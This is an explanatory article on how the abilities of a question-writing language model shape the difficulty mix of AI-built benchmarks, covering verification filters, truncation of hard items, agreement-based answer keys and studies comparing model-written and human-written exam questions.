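# How the generating model's abilities skew the difficulty of AI-built evaluation sets

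## What is an AI-built evaluation set, and what makes a question hard?

An evaluation set, or benchmark, is a collection of questions with reference answers that researchers use to measure what a language model can do. People used to write nearly all of these questions, but language models now write many of them, and often the answers and grading programs too. A set made this way is AI-built. The generating model's abilities affect which questions are written, which pass checking, how hard the finished set is, and which models do well on it.

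### One question's path into a test

Suppose a developer wants to test everyday arithmetic and asks a model, here called the *generator*, for word problems. The generator writes, "A school is taking 130 pupils to a museum. Each bus seats 48. How many buses does the school need?" The question and its reference answer form one *item*.

The reference answer is called the *key*, and the generator usually writes it too. Dividing 130 by 48 gives about 2.71, so the right key is 3. A weak generator might write 2.71 or round down to 2. For a programming task, the key would be a set of test programs.

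A *verifier* then checks that the question makes sense and that the key is right. The verifier can be a second model, the generator again in a fresh session, a program or a person. A calculator isn't enough to check the bus problem, because 2.71 is the correct quotient but the number of buses must be a whole number. A strict verifier might also object that the question leaves out the teachers.

Next, the developer filters out near-duplicates and items that the verifier rejected. Many developers also run a few models on what remains. Some then remove the questions that every model gets right, and others keep only the questions that one chosen model gets wrong. Either rule would probably remove the bus problem today. The questions that are left go to the *test-takers*, the models whose ability the developer wants to measure, and a grader (a text comparison, a program or another model) marks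 their responses against the key.

One model can do all of this, or a developer can split the work among several models, as Zheng, Luo and colleagues did in *BenchBench* (2026). The same steps can produce questions about behaviour instead of skill, such as those Ethan Perez and colleagues had a language model write in 2022.

### Hard for whom?

The bus problem is fairly hard for an eight-year-old and trivial for a current model, so it has no single difficulty. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about school tests. Difficulty depends on both the item and the people taking it, so the same item can have different difficulty levels for different grades.

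A question's difficulty for people can differ greatly from its difficulty for models. *The Shared Word* (2026), a test of models on Dutch word puzzles, includes 43 puzzles that all three human judgments got wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of them. The researchers reviewed these puzzles by hand and could not find a single cause for the model's advantage. Still, model accuracy generally rises with the number of correct human judgments.

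Difficulty also varies between models. LeetCode, a site of programming exercises, labels its problems Easy, Medium or Hard. *PerfArena* (2026) reports pass rates of 99% for GPT-6 Astra and 73% for GPT-5.4-mini on 33 Hard problems, each in seven programming languages. Eleven of the 13 models compared passed at least 90% at every level, so for them the Hard problems were barely harder than the Easy ones.

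### Solve rate, discrimination and a formula

An item's *solve rate* is the share of attempts at it that are correct. The figure means little unless we know which model or group made the attempts. Even then, a raw average can mislead because it ignores which models failed. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* that an item that only weak models fail is easier than one that strong models fail, regardless of how many models fail each.

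Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, deals with this by estimating the ability of every test-taker and the difficulty of every item together. In the version that Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, apply to language models, the chance of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − b)))

Here b is the item's difficulty, on the same scale as ability. When ability equals b, the chance of success is one half. The item's *discrimination*, a, sets how steeply that chance climbs as ability rises, and so how well the item separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones.

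*Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) reports a median difficulty of 0.41 and a median discrimination of 1.49 for the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. For an item with both median values and a model of ability 1.41, one unit above the item's difficulty, the exponent is −1.49. Since exp(−1.49) is 0.225, the model's chance of success is 1/1.225, or 82%. A model one unit below the item's difficulty has an 18% chance. If the discrimination were only 0.3, the two models' chances would be 57% and 43%, and a correct answer would be weak evidence of which model gave it.

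How useful an item is therefore depends on the model being tested. Hofmann and colleagues measure this with Fisher information, which for this formula is a² × P × (1 − P). For the item above, it is 0.56 when the model's ability matches the difficulty. It falls to about 0.025 when the model's ability is three units higher and it almost always answers correctly. When they simulated a model improving during training, the most useful items in one well-known set shifted from the very easy to the very hard.

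Low discrimination in an item is also a warning sign, because Hofmann and colleagues found that many such items have wrong answer keys. For example, if the key for the bus problem were wrongly set to 2, every competent model would fail it, so its solve rate would fall to nearly zero and it would look like the hardest item in the set.

A set's *difficulty distribution* is how its items are spread from easy to hard. Two models that tie on a set of mostly easy questions may be far apart on hard ones, so the distribution can determine which model scores higher. Sun and colleagues estimated item difficulties for 25 popular benchmarks and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. On ten benchmarks, spreading the items evenly would mean moving them by an average of at least a tenth of that range. Eight had an empty gap at least that wide, and a model that improves only within such a gap may show no gain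 in its score. People wrote most of these questions, so uneven distributions are not unique to AI-built sets. A developer who cares about hard problems should want more of them than an even spread would provide.

### Three things called "difficulty"

Work on AI-built tests uses "difficulty" for three different quantities. *Declared difficulty* is the level the generator assigns to its own item, as when a developer requests two Hard questions and gets two labeled Hard. *Judged difficulty* is the level a model or person assigns after reading the item. *Measured difficulty* comes from test-takers' solve rate, either directly or through the formula above. Only measured difficulty is evidence of how hard an item is, and it depends on a correct answer key.

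Declared difficulty has been a poor predictor of which questions real students get wrong. An and Wang (2026), in *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty*, had two small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, write multiple-choice questions for data science courses, split equally between Easy, Medium and Hard. Students gave 7,888 responses to 311 of the questions. The rank correlation between the label and the share of wrong answers was 0.06, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Questions with harder labels did have longer wording and more digits.

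About 70% of the questions were answered correctly by everyone, which leaves little variation for any label to predict. Good labels should still have marked most of the missed questions as Hard, but each question had about 25 responses, and a single slip was enough to count it as missed. The result is a good reason to distrust such labels on an easy quiz, but it is weaker evidence against them on a set with a wide range of difficulty.

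Judged difficulty does better, though not reliably. *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) compared 12 models' difficulty ratings for questions from two American medical licensing exams with real candidates' results. The best rank correlations, both from Claude Opus 5, were 0.44 and 0.49. These are higher than the correlation of about 0.25 that a specialised system from 2024 achieved on one of the exams, and good enough to sort questions roughly by difficulty. But some models underrated the hardest questions. None of the three GPT-5.6 models placed any question from the larger test above the 68th percentile of difficulty, although 41 of its 201 questions belonged to the hardest of five bands.

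Wang and colleagues found a more extreme case of the same error with 1,443 reading and writing questions from a college admission test. They gave several GPT models a question and asked for a label. For the questions that the test itself classes as hard, the labels came out like this:

| Model | Called easy | Called medium | Called hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 20% | 57% | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5% | 52% | 43% |
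| GPT-5 | 57% | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 57% | 38% | 5% |

The two most capable models were the worst at spotting hard questions. Wang and colleagues suggest a "curse of knowledge", in which a model that can easily answer nearly everything has trouble predicting where a student would struggle. Two other results fit this explanation. GPT-5's labels agreed less with the true difficulty levels when it reasoned at length than when it reasoned minimally, and it recognised more of the hard questions when prompted to answer as a weak student. A much smaller model that the researchers trained on questions with known levels beat every GPT model they prompted without examples.

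Those exams measure what is hard for people, while an AI-built set usually has to be hard for models, which may be tougher to judge. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) tests whether a simple statistical readout of models' internal activity can predict difficulty. The best correlation was 0.88 for competition problems with human difficulty ratings, but only 0.58 for school arithmetic problems whose ratings came from other models' attempts. The two sets of problems differ, and ratings based on model attempts are noisy, so the gap doesn't prove that difficulty for models is harder to judge. Still, the result gives developers little reason to ask a model how other models will do instead of measuring it.

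### Why developers hand the writing to models

One motive for building evaluation sets with AI is saturation, when most models score near the maximum and a test no longer tells them apart. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) traces this in mathematics. Models took roughly three years to pass 90% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, but Grok-3 scored 93.3% on the 2025 problems of AIME, an American competition, as soon as they came out.

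Replacement questions take a lot of expert time. A typical problem in FrontierMath, a set written by professional mathematicians, takes a specialist several hours to solve, and the hardest take days. Grading can take as much time. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that experts spent two days together at Harvard grading AI-written proofs, in an accelerated version of a review that normally takes half a year or more. Test questions can also end up in a model's training data, which is called contamination and may inflate the model's score. Fresh questions are the obvious remedy, and a generator can supply thousands of them.

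Marro and colleagues give a deeper reason. They describe a "post-comprehension regime" in which at least one of four things is true: people can no longer reliably write questions at the frontier; they can't practically check a reference answer; they can't assess a whole response; or difficulty labels have lost their meaning because nobody can tell a hard question from an ambiguous one. If all four hold, models have to write the questions, no answer key can be trusted automatically, and difficulty has to be inferred from who succeeds and who fails.

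A human checker may be unable to certify a fifty-page proof but can often decide whether one particular step contains one particular error. The researchers therefore count an answer as correct if no rival model can point to an error that holds up on inspection. In their trial, eight models each wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, for a total of 352. A question entered the test only if its generator's own answer survived criticism from every other model. A panel of models ruled on alleged errors, and human experts stepped in only when the panel was not unanimous, which took about 90 hours of their time. Model use cost about $3,300. A formula related to the one above then estimated difficulty from the outcomes alone. The resulting ranking of models had rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 with the models' scores on three human-written competitions.

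That is encouraging, though a roughly correct ranking is easy to get when the models range from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. Marro and colleagues also acknowledge a weakness in their standard of correctness, since an answer can survive today's critics and still be wrong. The method also needs subjects, like mathematics and programming, where a checker can identify a specific error.

The regime has partly arrived. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI, yet the June 2026 revision, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, had to address errors in 42% of them. That is strong evidence that expert-written answer keys at this level are unreliable. Still, Epoch AI eventually found the errors, correcting 135 problems and removing 12, so checking was very hard but not impossible.

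People can still write hard questions when a program can check the answers. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 open problems from a catalogue of those associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so nobody needs to know the answer beforehand. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%. Someone still has to state each problem correctly in formal terms, and the approach works only in subjects that allow formal proof. In other subjects, the case for having models write questions is much stronger, and so is the need to know how their abilities affect the test.

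A model that generates questions and has to answer them correctly will tend to leave out the ones it can't answer, which makes the set too easy for stronger models. Keeping only the questions that a chosen model fails makes the set hard, but skews it toward that model's weaknesses and any questions with wrong answer keys.

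## How does the writing model's ability shape the mix of questions?

The number of hard questions in an AI-built set depends on how often the generator writes them and on how many get through checking. For any difficulty level d,

share of d in the finished set ∝ proposal rate(d) × pass rate(d)

The proposal rate is the fraction of the generator's candidate questions that belong to level d. The pass rate is the chance that a candidate at that level gets an answer key and survives every check. Level d's share of the final set is the product of these two rates, divided by the sum of the products for all levels. The generator's ability affects both rates, and its limits tend to lower both for hard questions.

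### What the generator proposes

Language models mostly write typical text when given an open-ended prompt. Part of the cause is the tuning developers do after the main training to bring a model's answers closer to what people prefer. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reviews the evidence, including a study that found that models tuned on human feedback write less varied text than models trained only to imitate example answers. Another study it covers traced a stock story pattern involving the name Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's tuning data.

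Generated test questions can be just as repetitive. In a training method called R-Zero, one copy of a small model writes maths questions and another copy tries to solve them. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) took 200 questions from R-Zero's fifth round and had GPT-5.6 Sol group those that set the same task in different words or with different numbers. Three groups made up 59.5% of the sample. R-Zero penalises repetition, but it compares wording, so it split the largest group into 22 clusters. It also rewards the question writer whenever the solver's answers are evenly split, which may have favoured a few templates that reliably split them. A model that is prompted to write questions, without this training, might repeat itself less.

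Many people can solve most of the problems in textbooks and on websites, so a generator that tends toward typical content probably proposes hard questions less often. Typical questions can still be hard, though, since a generator could write the same hard question repeatedly.

Developers can counteract the generator's influence on the mix of questions. *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (2025) describes giving the generator example problems that a student model had handled badly. On two sets of maths problems, the student then got more of the new questions wrong than it did when the examples were random. Li and colleagues' method targets repetition instead. It compares each new question with eight others and rejects it if any of them sets the same task. A question type that makes up 30% of the batch then gets through only about 6% of the time, while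 one that makes up 10% gets through 43%.

### What the checks remove

Asking the generator for hard questions helps only if those questions pass checking, and checking a question often means solving it. In a hypothetical example, candidate questions are spread evenly over five difficulty levels. The developer has the generator solve each question twice, independently, and keeps the question if both solutions are correct. The pass rate is the square of the generator's solve rate. The last two columns give the solve rates of two test-takers, A and B.

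| Level | Share of pool | Generator's solve rate | Pass rate | Share of survivors | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 20% | 0.98 | 0.960 | 39.5% | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.90 | 0.810 | 33.3% | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.70 | 0.490 | 20.2% | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.40 | 0.160 | 6.6% | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 5 (hardest) | 20% | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.4% | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The pass rates add up to 2.43, so level 5 questions make up 0.01/2.43, or 0.4%, of the questions that remain. Losing one end of the difficulty distribution like this is called truncation.

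On the full pool, A scores 70% and B scores 57%. On the surviving items, they score about 89% and 83%, so the gap halves from 13 points to 6.5. Levels 4 and 5 accounted for more than two-thirds of the original gap but make up only 7% of the surviving items, while 73% come from levels 1 and 2, where A and B are almost equally good.

A stricter check makes the answer keys more reliable, but it also removes more of the hard questions. If the developer required only one correct solution, level 5 questions would make up 3.2% of the questions that pass. If the developer required three, they would make up about 0.05%.

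The example assumes that all items in a level are equally hard for the generator. Suppose instead that it always solves a tenth of the level 5 items and never solves the rest, and that the other levels also split into items it always solves and items it never solves. A second solution would then remove no further items, and level 5 would keep its 3.2%. Real generators probably fall between these two cases.

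Writing more questions doesn't change each difficulty level's share of the set. With 1,000 candidates, two level 5 items survive, too few to correct the mix by giving them more weight. With a million candidates, 2,000 survive, but they are still 0.4% of the set. In *Competency Problems* (2021), Gardner, Merrill and colleagues derived a similar result for datasets written by people. Suppose the word "amazing" is equally common in positive and negative film reviews, but whenever writers draft a negative review containing it, they discard the draft with probability r and start again. Among the finished reviews that contain the word, the positive share is 1/(2 − r). If r is one half, that share is two-thirds, however many reviews they write.

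Real checks show the same pattern. In *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (2026), model critics screened answers to competition problems from the MATH dataset. The rejected samples were consistently more complex than the accepted ones, and getting the same gain in accuracy on harder problems required rejecting more of them. Many of those rejections were surely right, because models make more mistakes on complex problems. But the set loses hard problems whether the rejected samples were flawed or merely difficult.

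Rare content can disappear for the same reason. In *CasualSynth* (2026), generators have to write a text around a given combination of facts. They fail more often when the combination is rare or counterintuitive, so discarding failed texts also discards rare cases. The paper proposes keeping the combination, telling the model what went wrong and letting it try again a limited number of times. This reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it.

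### Agreement isn't correctness

The five-level example depends on somebody knowing the right answers, but often nobody knows the answer to a newly generated question. Many developers therefore keep a question when several solutions reach the same answer, and use that answer as the key.

This changes the pass rate. If p is the generator's solve rate and m is the chance that two wrong answers match, the pass rate for two solutions is

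p² + (1 − p)² × m

The second term is the chance that the generator makes the same mistake twice. Suppose m is 0.3 at every level. The pass rate for level 5 rises from 1% to 25%, and its share of the survivors rises from 0.4% to 9%. This doesn't fix the truncation, because 96% of the surviving level 5 items have the wrong key, as do about 14% of the items in the whole set. Like the bus problem with a wrong key, these items make the set look harder than it is. The wrong keys may also favour the generator, since they are its own mistakes.

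*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of more than 350 models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. The paper also studies repeated answers from GPT-4.1 on questions where its most common answer was wrong. A simulation that spread the wrong answers evenly over the options reproduced only 34% to 55% of the observed agreement. When the simulation made certain wrong answers more likely for each question, it reproduced 81% to 93% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, and 59% to 78% on AIME problems. So a model's wrong answers to a question tend to cluster, and agreement is useful but limited evidence that an answer is right.

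Larger models can still make mistakes that an agreement check can't catch. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 extra answers to each question that a model had got wrong. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, errors that varied between samples were much rarer in larger models, while self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common. As models improve, a growing share of their remaining mistakes may therefore be ones that pass an agreement check. The models tested are old, and the questions were about trivia and school science, so the trend may not hold for current models on hard reasoning.

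Using a verifier from another developer should help, though perhaps less than it seems. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which studied models judging which of two responses is better, found that judges from different providers shared about as many errors as judges from the same provider. Both results may be right, since Tan and colleagues counted only errors that the second model repeated every time, and recalling a fact is a different task from judging a response, but either way agreement among eight models is weaker evidence than eight independent checks would be.

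Agreement filters can also let through a higher share of flawed questions when they are set to select for difficulty. R-Zero keeps only questions whose most common answer accounts for 30% to 80% of the solver's attempts, since questions with more agreement are too easy to teach the solver anything. But ambiguous or impossible questions also produce scattered answers, so they can pass the filter. GPT-5.6 Sol judged 76.5% of the generated questions valid in the first round but only 39.5% in the fifth. Of the fifth-round questions that passed the filter, it judged only 27.6% valid. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the estimated accuracy of R-Zero's majority-vote answers fell from 79% to 63% during training.

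Some developers accept the loss of hard questions to avoid this. *SwS* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that generates maths problems for training. One model writes a problem, and a stronger reasoning model answers it several times. The system drops any problem on which fewer than half of the answers agree because it may be "excessively complex or unsolvable", although the level of agreement alone doesn't show which.

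### DART-Math, a measurement from 2024

The clearest measurement of truncation comes from training data. Developers often teach a model mathematics by having another model answer existing questions many times and keeping the correct answers, a method called rejection sampling. In *DART-Math*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined a widely used dataset that GPT-3.5 had produced this way from MATH's training questions. MATH has five difficulty levels, and level 5, the hardest, contains the most questions. GPT-3.5 produced no correct answer to 51.1% of the level 5 questions, so those questions were missing from the dataset. Level 5 supplied only 10.5% of the dataset's answers.

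The dataset's builders had sampled the same number of answers for every question, which leaves hard questions with fewer correct answers. Tong and colleagues instead kept sampling until each question had enough correct answers. In one version, the target was 40 for every question. In the other, it rose with the share of failed attempts, up to 192 for the hardest questions. This worked because even a small model occasionally gets hard questions right. With more than 100 attempts per question, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 90% of a sample of MATH test questions at least once. The method required about 150 million sampled answers, or 160 days of computing on one A100 chip.

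Training on the rebalanced data improved models by very different amounts. Llama3-8B scored 46.6% on MATH, compared with 39.7% after training on an equally large dataset from ordinary rejection sampling. For two stronger models, the average gain across six tests was only about one point. Tong and colleagues suspect that those models had already learned most of what they could from the questions, so new questions would have helped more than new answers.

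Later work found that the imbalance grows if the process repeats. In *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*, Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024) had models answer questions, train on their own correct answers and start again. The self-generated data had fewer difficult problems than the original data, and its answers were shorter and more predictable. Progress stopped after the third round. Results improved when the researchers added a correct worked solution for every question a model had failed to solve.

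Ding and colleagues also tried to use less computation than brute-force sampling by giving the model hints, such as the final answer, part of a worked solution or a stronger model's comments on its failed attempt. *FastMCTS* (2025) instead uses a search that builds on promising partial solutions. This search produced a more even spread of correct solutions across difficulty levels than rejection sampling did, especially for harder problems.

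### Does rare content keep disappearing?

Ding and colleagues' result is one case of a broader worry about training models on model-written data. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, argue that rare content disappears first. This is partly due to chance. Content that appears on average once in every 1,000 samples has a 37% chance of being absent from any given batch of 1,000. If the next model learns only from a batch without that content, it and its successors may never produce it.

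Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before. Later models produced more of the text to which the first model assigned a high probability. They also produced some text that the first model would never have written, which the researchers attribute to accumulated errors. Unusual text therefore remained, but some of it was wrong. Performance declined only slightly when a random 10% of the original data was mixed into each round of training.

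The main reply to warnings about model collapse is that hardly anyone replaces all their earlier training data with synthetic data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that performance doesn't collapse if synthetic data accumulates alongside real data. In *Position* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues found eight different definitions of "model collapse" across 28 papers. They point out that many of the most alarming results assume developers delete all earlier data after every round. Under more realistic conditions, they expect some rare content to disappear but no catastrophic decline. They say it's unclear how much would disappear or how fast.

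Keeping the original data isn't always enough to preserve variety if every new sample has to pass a narrow filter. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) studied a mathematical model in which real and synthetic data accumulate, but a filter admits only the new samples closest to a fixed target. The data keeps some of its variety indefinitely without the filter, but adding the filter makes variety shrink toward zero, even though nobody deletes the original data. The proof relies on bell-shaped distributions and a target that never moves, so it gives little indication of how fast a real dataset would narrow.

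### From training data to test sets

The selection formula is simple arithmetic, so it applies to tests just as it does to training data. The evidence about repeated training is much less applicable, because developers usually build a test in a single pass with a fixed generator, leaving no chain of models in which losses can build up. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that even when a fixed model repeatedly processes its own output, the variety of its sentences can increase. Losses could build up if developers used each batch of questions as examples for the next batch or as training data for the next generator.

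A training set can contain dozens of answers to one question, but a test usually includes each question once. The 51.1% of level 5 questions that DART-Math reports as dropped is therefore a better guide to what a test might lose than level 5's 10.5% share of the answers. But that figure reflects what GPT-3.5 could solve. A current model can solve far more of MATH, so the same check would now start removing questions at a higher level of difficulty.

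The repair is the hardest part to transfer. People wrote MATH's questions and answer keys, so Tong and colleagues could recognise and keep a correct answer even when a model produced it only once in 100 attempts. Hints based on the correct answer also require knowing it. If a new question has no trusted key, that one correct answer would probably be outvoted, and the question would either be dropped or enter the test with a wrong key. Extra attempts help only if something else, such as a program or a proof checker, can confirm the answer.

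Invalid questions that get through also do more harm in a test than in a training set. Li and colleagues trained a model on 1,273 generated questions, of which 507 (40%) were invalid, and compared it with a model trained on the same set after GPT-5.6 Sol had repaired the invalid ones. The first model averaged 46.5% on seven maths benchmarks and the second 49.9%, a difference of only 3.4 points. In a test with the same proportion of invalid questions, 40% of the marks would depend on questions that have no valid answer.

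## Are model-written questions easier in practice?

If generators mostly propose typical questions and checks remove many of the harder ones, model-written questions should be easier on average than human-written ones. In most comparisons that gave both kinds to the same test-takers, the model-written questions were easier, but the size of the gap varies a lot, and the generator's ability often can't explain it.

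### Questions for retrieval systems

A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and gives them to a language model, which writes the answer. Companies want to test these systems on their own documents, which have no ready-made questions. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) tested whether model-written questions would suffice. GPT-4o wrote 100 questions about each of four document collections, and the study compared them with 94 to 100 human questions about the same collections. The prompt simply gave GPT-4o a document and asked for questions that the document could answer.

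The systems consistently scored higher on GPT-4o's questions. The researchers suggest that these questions were simpler and shared more words with the documents and the answer keys. Shared wording helps because the search step looks for passages that resemble the question. The top-ranked passage was usually enough to answer the model-written questions, but on most of the human-written sets, a system that could retrieve only one passage did clearly worse.

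People asking real questions haven't read the answer and can be vague. One person asked "How many state parks are there in Virginia?", whose answer was 6 in 1936 and 38 in 2016. From the same kind of source, GPT-4o generated a question about which award a named actor had won at a named film festival in 2009.

However, some of the gap may come from the format of the answer keys. Several of the scores measured how closely an answer's wording matched the key. The human keys averaged four words in one collection and 204 in another, while GPT-4o's keys varied much less. A correct answer in a full sentence loses marks against a four-word key, however easy the question is. The finding about retrieved passages is less affected by this problem, so it is better evidence that GPT-4o's questions really were easier.

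An easy set can still be useful for some purposes. Search settings ranked in much the same order on the model-written questions as on the human-written ones, but the model-written questions were unreliable for choosing which language model should write the answers.

### Exams that people sat

Medical schools offer cleaner comparisons because both kinds of question can have the same format and cover the same topics. In a Bonn study, *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions* (Laupichler, Eigster and colleagues, 2026), a lecturer and GPT-4o each wrote one question on each of 20 neurophysiology topics. A specialist checked GPT-4o's questions for accuracy but not for difficulty. Students answered 77% of GPT-4o's questions correctly, compared with 48% of the lecturer's.

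Linde, Fichter and colleagues (2026) used the same model in a Cologne study, *Psychometric properties and detectability of GPT-4o–generated multiple-choice questions*, and found almost no gap in difficulty. They aimed to match the difficulty of the human-written questions. GPT-4o wrote two candidates for each of 24 topics, and the researchers used the second if the first was too easy or otherwise unsuitable. For two topics, they rejected both and prompted the model again. The students and physicians who took the test guessed correctly whether a person or GPT-4o had written a question 49% of the time, no better than chance.

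Three other studies fall on either side of the Cologne result:

- In Hong Kong, Law, So and colleagues (2025), in *AI versus human-generated multiple-choice questions for medical education*, gave doctors a mock exam by GPT-4o three weeks before their real, human-written exam.
- In Australia, Knight, McGee and Malau-Aduli (2026), in *Assessing the Utility of AI Versus Human-Created MCQs in Pediatric Medical Education*, picked 25 questions from 120 that Microsoft Copilot had written, and a paediatrician wrote another 25.
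- In Singapore, Sze, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Edited Generative AI-Assisted Multiple-Choice Questions in Postgraduate Family Medicine*, compared educators' own questions with GPT-5.1 questions that educators had edited.

| Study | Test-takers | Questions of each kind | Correct, model-written | Correct, human-written | Discrimination, model-written | Discrimination, human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
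| Laupichler and colleagues | 145 students | 20 | 77% | 48% | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Law and colleagues | 24 doctors | 100 | 78% | 69% | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Knight and colleagues | 159 students | 25 | 66% | 59% | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Linde and colleagues | 82 students, 46 physicians | 24 | 67% | 65% | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Sze and colleagues | 73 doctors | 30 | 64% | 70% | 0.09 | 0.18 |

Some of these studies measure discrimination as the correlation between getting a question right and doing well on the rest of the test. Others use the difference in success rate on the question between the highest and lowest scorers, so figures can be compared within a row but not between rows.

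Two more studies found small differences. *Quality assurance and validity of AI-generated single best answer questions* reports 70% correct on model-written questions and 64% on human-written ones, a gap that was not statistically significant. In *Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Generating Multiple-Choice Questions in Anesthesiology*, a customised GPT with access to lecture slides and past exam questions wrote 15 questions. Students scored 79% on these and 81% on 14 questions written by faculty.

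The model-written questions were easier in five of these seven studies, and the median gap was about six points. *The use of large language models in generating multiple choice questions* (Riehm, Nanji and colleagues, 2026) pooled three older comparisons between ChatGPT 3.5 and human authors and found a similar gap, with the model's questions 5.9 points easier. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 8.5 points harder to 20.2 points easier, and the researchers rated the certainty of this evidence as very low. Six points is a reasonable guess for an average medical exam, but the gap on any particular exam could be very different.

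### What "no significant difference" means here

The Singapore study shows why these results are easy to misread. Each doctor answered both kinds of question. They scored lower on the GPT-5.1 questions, and the gap was very unlikely to be due to chance. But when Sze and colleagues compared the average difficulty of the two groups of questions, the difference was not statistically significant.

Both results can be right. The doctors found these 30 questions harder than the other 30, but questions vary so much that another 30 from each source might have given the opposite result. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 19 points harder to 6 points easier. A developer needs the comparison between questions to predict how hard a generator's next set will be. Only the Bonn and Hong Kong studies found a significant difference in that comparison, and the other studies had too few questions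 to rule out a moderate one.

The Singapore questions may also have been harder because some were flawed. On six of the 30 GPT-5.1 questions, stronger doctors did worse than weaker ones, compared with three of the educators' questions. This can happen when the answer key is wrong or a second option is defensible. Expert editing had made the questions look sound, and the doctors rated both kinds as equally clear and difficult.

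### What differs besides the author?

GPT-4o wrote the model-written questions in Bonn, Hong Kong and Cologne, where the gaps were 29, 9 and 2 points, so its ability can't explain why the gaps differ. Differences among the human question writers probably explain much of the variation. Across the seven studies, the share of correct answers varied more on human-written questions (48% to 81%) than on model-written ones (64% to 79%). The Bonn gap is so large partly because one lecturer wrote unusually hard questions. In Cologne, eight specialists wrote the human-written questions and colleagues reviewed them.

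A lack of ability also probably doesn't explain why GPT-4o wrote easy questions. Law and colleagues cite studies in which it scored 90% to 100% on some medical exams, so it could probably have answered harder questions than it wrote. No one in these studies required it to solve its own questions repeatedly, either. The shortage of hard questions therefore more likely came from a low proposal rate in the selection formula than from a low pass rate.

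The prompt affects what a model proposes. Knight and colleagues asked Copilot for questions on "common paediatrics topics", which encourages easy ones. In Hong Kong, reviewers classed 84 of GPT-4o's 100 questions as testing memory or understanding rather than application or analysis, compared with 56 of the human-written ones. But the prompt had not asked for application or analysis, and the reviewers knew which questions came from the model. The Cologne researchers' instructions and selection of questions may have closed most of the gap, but the study had no unselected questions for comparison, so it could not confirm this.

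Matching topics removes only part of the problem, because questions on the same topic can test easy or obscure points. Timing can also affect scores. The Hong Kong doctors had three more weeks to study before the human-written exam, which should have helped them. They still did worse on it, so the extra study time can't explain the gap, though the pressure of a real exam might have contributed.

Weak wrong answers can also make multiple-choice questions easier. Knight and colleagues counted a wrong option as working if at least 5% of students chose it. Copilot's questions averaged 2.12 working wrong options, and the paediatrician's averaged 2.72. Adding the correct answer leaves about 3.1 and 3.7 plausible options, so a random guess among them would succeed 32% or 27% of the time. For a student who knows half the answers and guesses the rest, this difference would add two to three points,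 less than half of the measured seven-point gap. Even this may be an overestimate, because students choose fewer wrong options on any question they find easy.

Access to the source text is another possible cause in the retrieval study, since a person who writes questions with the document open might also echo its wording. To separate this from the effect of having a model write the questions, researchers would have to give people and a model the same documents and instructions. To measure the effect of the model's ability, they would have to keep the documents and instructions fixed and change only the model, which is closer to what Zheng and colleagues do in *BenchBench*.

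### Do models know how hard their questions are?

Asking for harder questions works best if the generator can tell which questions are hard. In An and Wang's data science courses, the generators' Easy, Medium and Hard labels had almost no relationship with students' results. The generators also labelled the kind of thinking each question required, from recall to analysis. These labels had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the difficulty labels, but a correlation of only 0.02 with measured difficulty. A developer who used one label to check the other would have gained false confidence. This is also a reason not to assume that the Hong Kong questions were easier because more of them tested recall.

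Tabib and Deedar (2025), in *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments*, asked GPT-4o to write 385 Hard programming problems, removed any remarks about difficulty, and then asked it to label each problem's difficulty. It labelled 384 Medium and one Hard. When it labelled 385 problems that LeetCode classes as Hard, it called 321 of them Easy, 43 Medium and only 21 Hard.

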